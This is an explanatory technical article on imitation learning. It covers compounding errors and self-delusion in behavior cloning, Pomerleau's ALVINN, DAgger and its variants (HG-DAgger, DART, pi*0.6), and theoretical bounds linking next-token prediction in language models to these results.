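# Compounding errors and self-delusion in models that learn by imitating others

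## What does it mean to train a model on other agents' behavior?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task from records of someone else performing it. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopters, robot arms and video games. The first stage of training a large language model, in which the model learns to predict the next word of existing text, is also a form of imitation learning. Foster, Block and Misra explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the approach is appealing because people can often easily demonstrate a task, such as grasping an object, while a formula that scores every attempt is hard to write. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, depends on such a score because the model tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring.

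A model trained on records of an agent's behavior can predict what that agent would do next. Its builders usually want it to do the task itself, so they let it act on its predictions. This can go wrong in two ways. Small mistakes can lead the model into situations that don't appear in the records, and the model can treat its own action as if a well-informed expert had chosen it. The two failures may look the same from outside, because in both the model goes wrong after something it did itself, but fixing one may not fix the other.

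### Policies, trajectories and cloning

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. For a driving network, s might be the current camera image and a the angle of the steering wheel. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, which is the ordered record of observations and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to step T. The number of steps, T, is the horizon. The agent who produced the training records is conventionally called "the expert", although the method doesn't require the agent to be skilled. Foster and colleagues allow any policy to be the expert and measure success by how close the learner comes to it.

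The simplest way to imitate is behavior cloning. The trainer splits the expert's trajectories into pairs, each with a situation and the action the expert took there, and uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the action from the situation. Training usually maximizes the sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ) over all recorded steps, which rewards the policy for putting high probability on the expert's actions. That sum doesn't depend on what would happen if the policy chose the actions itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, points out that a policy can therefore have a low error over the situations the expert visited and still have a large one over the situations it reaches when it runs.

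Researchers classify training data by whose actions produced it. On-policy data come from the model being trained, and off-policy data come from any other agent. Behavior cloning uses only off-policy data. The distinction depends on whose actions led to the situations in the data, so on-policy data can still have labels from an expert. For example, an expert can watch the model act and record what it should have done at each step.

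### Text as a record of behavior

Language models fit this scheme with almost no adjustment. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The situation is the prompt plus every token so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the training text. The world's response is just to append the new token to the text, so sₜ₊₁ is sₜ followed by aₜ. Foster and colleagues show that next-token prediction, the standard training objective for language models, is then behavior cloning, with the same sum of logarithms. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) had already drawn this equivalence.

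Generating text differs from driving in two ways. First, a skid or a gust of wind can push a car off course, but each token enters the text exactly as the model produced it. When a model writes alone, any departure from familiar text after the prompt therefore comes from its own output. Second, a language model's input includes all its past output, as far back as its context reaches, while a driving network may see only the current image. The language model can therefore use its earlier actions as evidence, which can help or mislead it.

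Later training often takes the same form. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a language model further on example answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls this off-policy in the most direct sense, because someone other than the model chose the trajectories. A stronger "teacher" model can supply richer targets by giving a probability for every possible next token, but the training is still off-policy if the texts are fixed in advance. As *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the student model practices only on openings taken from the data and gets no training in recovering from openings it wrote itself. In text models, this mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

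### From predicting to acting

During training, the model receives the expert's history up to step t and assigns probabilities to the next action. The training program compares these probabilities with what the expert did and adjusts the model. At step t + 1, the model again receives the expert's history, regardless of what it predicted at step t. A bad prediction therefore lowers the model's score but doesn't change the history it receives next.

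When the model is used, the program picks an action at random according to the model's probabilities and carries it out. The action changes the situation, and the new situation, often including a record of the action, becomes the model's next input. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a feedback loop that next-token prediction seemingly ignores. Ordinary supervised learning has no such loop. It assumes that the learner's predictions do not affect the environment, as *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) notes. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, for example, the error does not change the next photograph it is given.

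A good predictor that watches an expert at an unknown task soon infers which task it is, and its predictions improve. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same model does not, in general, adapt as quickly when it acts in the expert's place, although it was reasonable to hope it would. It does in restricted cases, notably when it can see everything that influenced the expert's choices.

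### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Dean Pomerleau met the first of these difficulties in the late 1980s at Carnegie Mellon University, where he built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer a converted Chevrolet van. His own account is more complicated than a simple story of failure and fix, in which the network saw only good driving and could not get back to its lane, so he gave it artificial off-center views.

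Pomerleau's 1988 conference paper *ALVINN* describes training the first ALVINN on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on a human driver. The generator varied the van's position and angle relative to the road, and the target for each image was the turn that would bring the van to the road's center seven meters ahead. The data therefore included off-center views paired with the correct steering. The network drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus. Pomerleau warned that a network trained on a human driver would need examples of recovering from mistakes as well as of accurate driving.

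He soon made that change. Generating the artificial images took about six hours of computing, and networks trained on gently curving artificial roads did badly on sharp real bends. His 1990 conference paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, presents the new scheme, training "on-the-fly", in which a person drives and the network learns to match the person's steering from the current camera image. This is behavior cloning, and it created the gap he had foreseen, because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road and the network never sees the road from anywhere else. His 1991 paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, lists this as one of two "potential problems". The other was that a long straight stretch would give the network so many similar images that it would forget how to take curves.

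Pomerleau considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), gives the reasons against it. Someone would have to switch learning off during each swerve away from the center, or the network would learn to swerve too. Repeating the maneuver in enough places would also be slow, and doing it in traffic would be dangerous. He instead used software to create the off-center views. The 1991 version shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 centimeters, and corrected the steering direction for each so that it would take the van back to the point the driver had been steering toward. Other versions also rotated the images. About five minutes of human driving was then enough to train a network.

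The thesis also describes a road test of three networks on 100 meters of paved bicycle path. The one trained without shifted views soon ran off the right side of the road, which Pomerleau attributed to its overlearning the long right turn at the end of its training. A second network, trained with shifted views, stayed on the road at an average of 29 centimeters right of center, and a third, which also kept a store of older images, averaged under 3 centimeters. More varied training data clearly helped, but the test does not show how much of the improvement came from examples of recovery.

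The remedy also depended on knowledge that is available for few tasks. Pomerleau could compute the correct steering for a view nobody had recorded because he knew the camera's position and could treat the road as flat. Even so, an early version of the image shifting smeared the lane markings at the image's edge, and the network learned to steer by the smears, which real images lack. Builders of household robots still face situations missing from their demonstrations, and they have no comparable formula for the right action. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on a single policy for a simulated housework competition, found that scripted recoveries raised success at turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75% in undertrained models. With human corrections, the score on one task rose from 0.267 to 0.367, but the difference was not significant. The team found no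 efficient way to collect such data for all 100 tasks and did not test it on the final, better-trained policy, so its value there is unknown.

### One road, two failures

Suppose a driver's recordings all come from within half a meter of the lane's center. A policy cloned from them twice steers slightly too far left and ends up a full meter off. The recordings contain no examples from that position, so the policy has to extrapolate. It is now more likely to make an error, and the next one takes the car further out. This is called compounding error, where one mistake leads to situations in which further mistakes are more likely. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

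Better data and a better fit both help reduce compounding errors. Demonstrations of recovery show the model what to do in unfamiliar situations, and more demonstrations tend to make the first error rarer. A policy that exactly matched the expert's probabilities in every situation the expert can meet would never leave those situations, so its behavior elsewhere would not matter. But an exact match may be impossible. Rohatgi and colleagues study models too limited to represent the expert, in which errors can still compound with length no matter how many demonstrations the models receive.

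Adding a radio to the expert's car illustrates the second failure. On 10 of 100 recorded drives, the radio warns that a lane is closed beyond a blind bend. The expert brakes before the bend and then changes lanes on those ten drives, but does neither on the other ninety. The recordings contain the camera images, pedals and steering, but not the radio. The warning is a hidden cause, a fact that influenced the recorded actions but is missing from the learner's data.

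A policy that fits these recordings perfectly, and whose inputs include its own recent actions, brakes before the bend with probability 10% and, after braking, changes lanes with probability 100%. This predicts the expert correctly, because the expert brakes only after a warning. But when the policy drives, it brakes at random, independently of the radio, so the chance that the lane is closed is still 10% after it brakes. It changes lanes anyway, and nine times out of ten there was no warning. In this error, called self-delusion, the policy conditions on its own action as evidence of a warning, when it should treat the action as an intervention and learn only from its effects.

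The same policy also fails to brake on nine in ten drives when the lane is closed. That failure comes from ignorance, since without the radio the policy cannot tell those drives from the others. The delusion lies only in the lane change. It would be easy to miss, because over many drives the policy brakes and changes lanes about as often as the expert did, so comparing actions alone would reveal no problem. Training on a million more recordings without the radio would not help, since they would show the same 10% and 100%.

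Recording the radio would remove the error. Ortega and colleagues show that once the model observes the cause, it can no longer draw false conclusions about that cause from its own action. They add that rich observations sometimes reveal the cause, as a roadside sign about the closure would here.

Real driving data often omits causes of the driver's actions. In the first ALVINN paper, Pomerleau reported that at a fork the network could output two very different directions at once and waver between them, because the image did not show which branch to take. Tai and colleagues describe a later study by Codevilla and colleagues that identified the driver's intended destination as the missing cause at intersections and gave the network a representation of it as an extra input. Wavering at a fork is a result of ambiguity rather than self-delusion, which also requires the network to treat a past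 action as a clue.

Both failures can occur in a single run, for instance if a needless lane change puts the car somewhere no recording covers. They still respond differently to the two most obvious remedies:

| | Compounding error | Self-delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A mistake leads to situations the demonstrations do not cover, where further mistakes are likelier | The data omit a fact that influenced the expert, and the model treats its own action as evidence about that fact |
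| Do more demonstrations help? | Usually, above all if they show recoveries; less so if the model is too limited to represent the expert | No, if they omit the same fact |
| Does a perfect fit to the data help? | Yes, if the fit holds in every situation the expert can meet | No; the perfectly fitted model makes the same error |

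## Why do an imitator's small errors compound, and how does DAgger limit them?

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much worse a cloned policy can do when it strays from the situations its expert visited. If the clone disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the expert's situations, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. An image classifier with the same error rate would average only Tε mistakes on T separate photographs.

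### The quadratic bound

Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of running a policy π for T steps, and write π∗ for the expert and π̂ for the clone. Let εₜ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at step t when the expert has made all the earlier choices. Let ε be the average of εₜ over the T steps, so the probabilities add up to Tε.

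Now start the expert and the clone in the same situation and expose them to the same chance events. Until the clone first disagrees, the two runs are identical, so the clone is still in a situation that the expert reached too. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. From that step on, the error rate on the demonstrations gives no information about what the clone will do. At worst it pays 1 at step t and at every later step, T − t + 1 steps in all, while the expert pays nothing. Adding up over all the steps at which the first disagreement could come gives

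J(π̂) − J(π∗) ≤ Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε.

If ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. Suppose the clone has a 0.1% chance of an error at every step, and the first error ruins that step and all later ones. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and adding these chances over 100 steps gives an expected cost of about 4.9. If each error instead affects only the step where it occurs, the expected cost is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Both clones perform equally well on the demonstrations. Doubling the task to 200 steps would roughly quadruple the expected cost to 18.8 if the first error ruins all later steps, but only double it, to 0.2, if the clone recovers after each error.

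The bound is higher than 4.9 because it treats every error as if it came at the start. The lecture slides *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) give a three-state example in which all errors do come at the start. The clone errs only at its first step, with probability Tε, which is 10% here. The error takes it to a state the expert never visits, where it stays and gets no reward. Its average error rate over the expert's steps is still 0.001, but its expected loss is 9.9. A general bound that uses only ε and T therefore can't be much lower than T²ε.

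Kääriäinen had already found quadratic growth in 2006, in a sequence-prediction problem. A button game in lecture notes by Vodrahalli (2017), *Imitation Learning*, shows how it can arise there. In each round the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons. The right button is the same as in the previous round if the picture shows a 0, and the other one if it shows a 1. In the demonstrations the expert's last press is always right, so a clone learns to combine the picture with the last press. After one slip of its own, this rule gives the wrong button every time, until a second slip cancels the first. With a slip rate of ε, the expected number of wrong presses is

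T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2,

which is the formula that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote from Kääriäinen. It comes to 4.7 for the numbers above. In very long games it approaches half of all rounds, because by then the clone is as likely to be right as wrong.

### What one wrong action costs

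The difference between 4.9 and 0.1 came entirely from what happened after an error. Ross and colleagues account for this in a second bound, which uses a quantity u: the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and finishes the task. A task is recoverable if u is small.

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Let hybrid t be a policy in which the learner makes the first t choices and the expert makes the rest. Hybrid 0 is then the expert and hybrid T is the learner, so the learner's extra cost is the sum of the T differences between neighboring hybrids. Hybrids t − 1 and t both let the learner make the first t − 1 choices, so they arrive at step t in the same situations with the same probabilities. They both also use the expert after step t. Their costs can differ only when the learner disagrees with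 the expert at step t itself, and then by at most u. If the learner disagrees with probability ε, averaged over the situations it reaches on its own, the sum is at most uTε:

J(π) ≤ J(π∗) + uTε.

In this bound, ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which behavior cloning neither measures nor controls. The value of u depends on the task and the expert. If the loss counts only disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, because the disagreements end once the expert takes over. On a wide, empty road, a good driver can correct a bad turn of the wheel within a few steps, so u stays small however long the trip is. At worst, u is as large as T, and the bound is no better than the quadratic one. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) suggests reading T in a similar way, as the time over which one mistake can spread rather than the number of decisions.

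An expected cost of 4.9 can therefore have two explanations. Perhaps the expert could get the car back on the road in one step, but the clone has no examples of this and keeps choosing wrongly. In that case u is 1 and the clone's error rate in its own situations is about 0.049, nearly fifty times its rate on the demonstrations. Training the clone on examples of recovery could lower that rate. Or perhaps the first error sends the car over a cliff. Then u is about 100, and training the clone on what to do after the fall would not help. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, call the requirement of a small u "μ-recoverability" and note that it often fails in risk-sensitive tasks.

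### DAgger line by line

To use the second bound, an engineer needs a policy that makes few errors in the situations it leads to. Those situations depend on the policy, which in turn depends on the situations in its training data. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proposed a direct solution for short tasks, called forward training. The engineer trains one policy for the first step, runs it for that step, hands control to the expert, and uses the expert's next action to train a separate policy for the second step. Each policy is therefore trained on the situations it will encounter. But a task with T steps needs T policies, which must be trained in order.

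DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, trains a single policy over several rounds:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form an acting policy πᵢ = βᵢπ∗ + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each step it uses the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's action otherwise.
3. Run πᵢ on the task and record every situation s that it reaches.
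4. Have the expert label each situation with the action it would take there, and add all the pairs (s, π∗(s)) to D.
5. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning, and begin the next round.
6. After the last round, keep whichever policy performs best in validation.

The mixing weight β is usually 1 in the first round, which makes that round plain behavior cloning. It can then drop straight to 0 or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. The guarantee requires only that the average of β over the rounds go to zero. Some help from the expert can be useful early on because the first policies are bad and, left alone, spend much of their time in situations a better policy would never reach.

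Step 4 distinguishes DAgger from watching an expert at work, because the expert's label goes into the dataset even if the car does something else. When the learner steers toward the ditch, the car follows the learner, and the dataset gains a view of the ditch paired with the expert's correction. Keeping the data from all previous rounds prevents the policy from losing its skill at ordinary driving after it has practiced recoveries. In the language-model counterpart, a teacher model replaces the expert and scores text the student wrote.

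### What the guarantee assumes

The analysis treats training as a repeated game. In round i the learner commits to a policy π̂ᵢ, and only then finds out its loss. For any policy π, let ℓᵢ(π) be its average disagreement with the expert in the situations reached in round i. Many standard learning methods have what theorists call the no-regret property. Over n rounds, their average loss exceeds that of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, by an amount γₙ that shrinks to zero:

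(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) ≤ min over π of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π) + γₙ.

Call the minimum on the right εₙ. DAgger's way of training on everything collected so far is a known method of this kind, Follow-the-Leader. When β is 0, the learner's own policy produces the situations in round i, so ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) is exactly the quantity that the uTε bound needs, the learner's error rate in its own situations. The average of these rates is at most εₙ + γₙ, and at least one policy must do as well as the average. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger has therefore produced a policy π̂ with

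J(π̂) ≤ J(π∗) + uTεₙ + a constant.

This version assumes unlimited data in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds the basic proof needs grows with u²T². The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl-shaped one with a single lowest point. This holds for regularized linear models but generally not for deep networks, although Bagnell reports that the method often works well anyway.

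A more serious condition is that εₙ must be small. The guarantee compares DAgger with the best policy in the class the engineer chose, such as all linear controllers. For εₙ to be small, one policy in that class has to agree with the expert across all the collected situations, including those that early, clumsy policies got into. If no policy in the class can do this, the guarantee is weak. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) constructs cases where this matters. In these cases, as the data grow, ordinary demonstrations lead to the best policy with certainty, while DAgger has some chance of settling on a worse one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that DAgger does nearly as well as the best policy in hindsight on the data it collected.

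DAgger also counts all disagreements with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the danger with a road along a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's label is always "straight ahead", which is very easy to imitate, so a learner that drives off immediately could agree with the expert very well. The paper's alternative, AggreVaTe, runs the learner up to a random moment, tries an action, and lets the expert finish the task. It records the total penalty over the rest of the run and trains the policy to choose actions with low recorded penalties.

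This deals with the cliff as long as the learner can drive almost as well as the expert. Otherwise, the recorded costs are too low. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert takes the short road without trouble, so its recorded cost is low, and AggreVaTe may send a less able learner down it, even though the learner could have managed the long road.

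### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the program steered a kart at constant speed around a track that floats in space, so a bad turn could send it over the edge. A person supplied the correct joystick positions. The program was a linear controller that received the colors of a 25 × 19 pixel version of the screen and updated the steering five times a second. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples.

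Behavior cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, since the laps were nearly all alike and showed few recoveries. It failed about three or four times per lap, according to Bagnell. SMILe, Ross and Bagnell's earlier method, which picks at random among the policies from all rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. Since DAgger found a linear controller that could stay on the track, behavior cloning failed because the human laps lacked the information needed to find one, not because linear controllers were too limited.

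The results were similar in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was instead a near-optimal planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner controlled four buttons (left, right, jump and speed) through four linear classifiers, using 27,152 yes-or-no features of the screen and recent history. Each method collected 5,000 examples per round for 20 rounds. The score was the average distance Mario traveled on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

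The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings didn't show how to get free, and adding more of them didn't help. DAgger averaged 2,980 units when the planner gave up control after the first round, and 3,030 when the planner's share of control halved each round. When that share fell by only a tenth each round, performance was still improving at the end. Ross and colleagues suggest that halving did slightly better because the planner occasionally freed a stuck Mario, which made the data more varied.

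In the handwriting task, the program read words one letter at a time, using an image of the current letter and its own guess about the previous one. The team split the dataset of about 6,600 words and 52,000 characters into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, until each part had been the test set. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Adding the previous letter, which was always correct during training, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain is much smaller than in the games, probably because a wrong guess corrupts only a small part of the next input, which still includes the image of the next letter.

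These learners were all linear, which may have favored DAgger. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues compared it with training on ordinary demonstrations in 100 random grid worlds, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares. DAgger did clearly better with linear classifiers. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, which could represent the expert's policy, the two methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate. Bagnell describes a test on real hardware, in which a small drone trained with DAgger flew between trees almost as well as its human pilot. Many of its crashes came from its narrow view. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit the same tree sideways while avoiding the next one.

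### The burden on the expert

Unlike a planning program, a person can't label a million situations without getting tired or confused. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain why people label poorly when they aren't in control. Drivers continually adjust their steering to how the car responds. If β is 0, the car never responds to the person, who has to guess the right steering angle without feeling its effect. If β is between 0 and 1, control jumps between person and program from one step to the next, and the car seems to respond late. People tend to overcorrect when this happens, as pilots sometimes do when they fight an aircraft's automatic controls. The labels may then teach the network to drive in a way the person never would in an ordinary car.

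A pilot study by Laskey, Chuck and colleagues suggests that the effect can outweigh DAgger's advantages. Ten people each taught a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster on a table, once by steering it and once by labeling its attempts afterwards. With 60 trajectories, the robots succeeded 60% of the time after ordinary demonstrations and only 40% after DAgger, a statistically significant difference. The labels were often inconsistent. The robot also spent much of its time in parts of the table that a competent policy would never visit, so many of the labels were of little use later. The study covered only one task, but it tested DAgger with people supplying the labels, which the Mario experiment did not.

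Labeling is also tedious, and retraining after every round takes computing time. The greatest practical problem may be safety, because DAgger lets an unfinished policy make mistakes. This is harmless in a racing game, where a kart that falls off the track is put back in the middle, but a car or a heavy robot arm can do real damage before anyone has labeled the correct actions.

### Human takeovers

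HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) lets the person take full control of the car. The learner drives while the person watches. When the car enters a situation the person judges unsafe, they take the wheel, bring the car back to safety and then return control. The program adds only the stretches under human control to the dataset, so every label comes from someone who can feel the car respond.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between parked cars. All the methods began with a policy cloned from 10,000 human actions and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavior cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the person's share of control shrank. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the quality of the labels was falling by then, but they did not test this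 directly.

Kelly and colleagues then repeated the comparison in a real car, with the road and obstacles simulated for safety. Over five obstacle layouts, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. These counts are too small to prove much, and they present them only as a sign that the method deserves more testing.

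HG-DAgger relies on a person to notice danger and take over in time, so Kelly and colleagues rule it out for tasks where people can't. It also records nothing while the learner is driving, so the dataset shows how to get out of trouble but has no labels for the moments just before a takeover, when a small correction might have prevented the trouble. DAgger's guarantee depends on labels from all the learner's situations, so it doesn't automatically apply to HG-DAgger.

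The takeovers also help show when the learner is likely to fail. Kelly and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks as the learner and measured how much the networks' outputs differed each time the person stepped in. They used the average from the later takeovers as a warning threshold. In simulation, runs that started where the networks differed by less than this threshold had about one-twelfth the collision rate of runs that started above it.

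### Noise in the demonstrations

*DART* (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories; Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) avoids putting the learner in control during training. A person demonstrates the task while software adds small random disturbances to their commands. The robot drifts, the person corrects it, and the dataset gains examples of recovery. Unlike the deliberate swerving that Pomerleau rejected for ALVINN, this does not teach the network to swerve, because the training target is the person's intended command without the software's noise.

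The disturbances should resemble the errors that the trained robot will make. With too little noise the person demonstrates few useful recoveries, and with too much the robot ends up in irrelevant or dangerous places. DART estimates the right noise in rounds. It trains a provisional policy on the demonstrations so far and compares that policy's commands with the person's. It then sets the noise to have the same pattern. If the policy's errors are mostly sideways, for example, the noise will be too. For normally distributed noise, this means using the covariance of the errors,

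Σ̂ = average of (π̂(s) − π∗(s))(π̂(s) − π∗(s))ᵀ,

where the average runs over the situations in the demonstrations. The software then scales Σ̂ up or down so that the total disturbance matches a guess at the final policy's error. The engineer has to supply this guess, perhaps from experience with similar tasks.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues compared the methods on simulated walking robots, with a program as the expert. DART performed about as well as DAgger, and on the humanoid, the most complex body, it needed as little as a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise lowered the expert's reward during training by only 5%, while the policies DAgger ran to collect data earned 80% less than the expert, so a real robot would fall much more during training with DAgger. In a physical test, four people taught a Toyota robot to push clutter aside and grasp an object, and DART performed 62% better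 on average than behavior cloning.

The theory behind DART assumes that the noise doesn't change the person's intentions. This assumption may be wrong, for the same reasons that shared control confuses drivers. The theory also predicts that the noise won't help if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. Pomerleau's worry about swerving in traffic also applies when a machine causes the swerves, although small ones are less alarming.

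### Robots that train on their own runs

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combined human takeovers with reinforcement learning in π∗0.6, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of two robot arms. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π∗0.6* how the model learned to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The team first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of the particular task. The robot then practiced, with an operator taking over during some runs, as in HG-DAgger, but not in others. People marked each run as a success or a failure.

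The training differs from DAgger in how it uses the robot's own actions. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. If an action shortens this estimate by more than expected, the program labels it "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The program always labels the operator's corrections positive, on the assumption that experts correct well. The model learns to predict every action given its label, so even failed attempts provide useful data. When the robot works, the model always receives the positive label.

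Practice more than doubled the number of successful espressos and mixed laundry items per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate on those tasks, compared with a version that had learned only from demonstrations. Success rates rose above 90% on every task except the mixed laundry. The robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the corrections, because each of the two rounds of box assembly combined 600 unaided runs with 360 that included takeovers. Output fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level after the second. When the robot practiced folding T-shirts and shorts without takeovers, its output still rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 runs each. In another test without takeovers, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. It succeeded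 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 runs. These two results show that a robot can improve by training on its own runs without an expert to correct it, provided someone judges the outcomes.

Amin and colleagues note that human corrections fell short of the ideal supervision DAgger's theory assumes. Taking over disrupts the run, even experts vary in how well they intervene, and a brief takeover can't teach subtle qualities such as overall speed. They used corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it had not found, and used reinforcement learning for finer improvements. People still had to score the runs and reset the scene between them.

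## Can an imitator that never acts during training avoid compounding errors?

DAgger needs an expert who is available while the learner practices. Often there are only recordings, as with most of the text that language models learn from. The quadratic bound, which suggests that recordings alone become less adequate as tasks get longer, describes a worst case. Since 2020, theorists have worked out much more precisely when that case arises.

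In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), Rajaraman and colleagues studied small discrete problems, where a policy is a table that lists an action for every state at every step. If each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, a clone trained on n demonstrations of a problem with S states and T steps can fall short of the expert's total reward by an amount proportional to ST²/n. They proved that no method can beat this rate in the worst case unless it knows in advance how the environment responds to actions. This holds even if the learner acts during training and asks the expert what to do in every state it reaches. In the hardest problems, one wrong action forfeits all later reward, so a practice run is effectively over after the first mistake and teaches the learner no more than a demonstration would.

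Follow-up work from 2021 showed that interaction does help when mistakes are recoverable. As Foster and colleagues summarize it, the shortfall then grows with uT instead of T², where u is again the largest shortfall that one wrong action can cause.

### Counting mistakes by the trajectory

Foster and colleagues found that cloning can avoid quadratic growth in a much wider range of problems. Their result concerns regret, the expected total reward that the clone gives up compared with the expert. Let R be the most reward that a single run can earn. If every step can pay 1, R equals T, and if only success at the end pays, R is 1. Let Π be the set of candidate policies that training chooses from, and |Π| the number of them. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, the argument has four steps:

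1. Training on the sum of log-probabilities picks the candidate that makes the recorded trajectories, taken as wholes, most probable. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own probabilities, and the environment's part is the same for every candidate. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit how far the clone's trajectories can differ from the expert's. With probability at least 1 − δ, D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. T does not appear, because each demonstration counts as one sample however long it is.
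2. Let ρ be the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once during a run. For a deterministic expert, ρ is at most 4D².
3. This probability is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control. Any particular run without a disagreement is equally likely either way, since it combines the same responses from the environment with the same choices by the clone. A limit on ρ in the expert's runs therefore also holds in the clone's own runs.
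4. If the two never disagree, the clone earns what the expert earns. If they do, it loses at most R. The regret is therefore at most Rρ.

Together these steps give

regret ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the clone loses at most 14% of R, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. Squaring the number of candidates to a trillion raises this limit to only 25%.

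The new bound is consistent with the T²ε bound. Since ρ is at most Tε, the fourth step gives T²ε again when R = T. The older analysis combined two worst cases that can't occur together here, by allowing a per-step error rate ε of about log|Π|/n and multiplying it by T². The per-step rate gets that high only if the clone is wrong at most steps of a few runs, and each of those runs can lose no more than R. If each bad run instead contains a single ruinous mistake, the per-step rate is about T times lower.

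Cloning's regret therefore grows at most linearly with T when every step gives a reward, and doesn't grow with T when R is fixed. Foster and colleagues also constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method must have regret proportional to T/n, even if the learner can query the expert and u is only 1. So for some sets of candidate policies, interaction can't improve the guarantee.

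### What the guarantee requires

The candidates must include the expert's policy, and the learner must see everything the expert acted on, which rules out hidden causes. Also, log|Π| must not grow with T. If a policy uses the same table at every step to assign one of A actions to each of S states, log|Π| is S log A. With a separate table for each step, it is TS log A, and the regret is quadratic again when every step gives a reward. Rajaraman and colleagues studied separate tables, so their result is consistent with the new one. In that setting, a version of DAgger replaces R in the bound with u, which is much smaller if mistakes are easy to correct. But nearly all practical imitation learning uses the same network weights at every step, and for such policies the bound for DAgger is usually no better than the one for cloning.

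The guarantee is weaker if the expert's choices are partly random, as a human writer's word choices appear to be. Regret then falls as 1/√n rather than 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as T² even when all steps share parameters, and querying the expert doesn't prevent this in the worst case.

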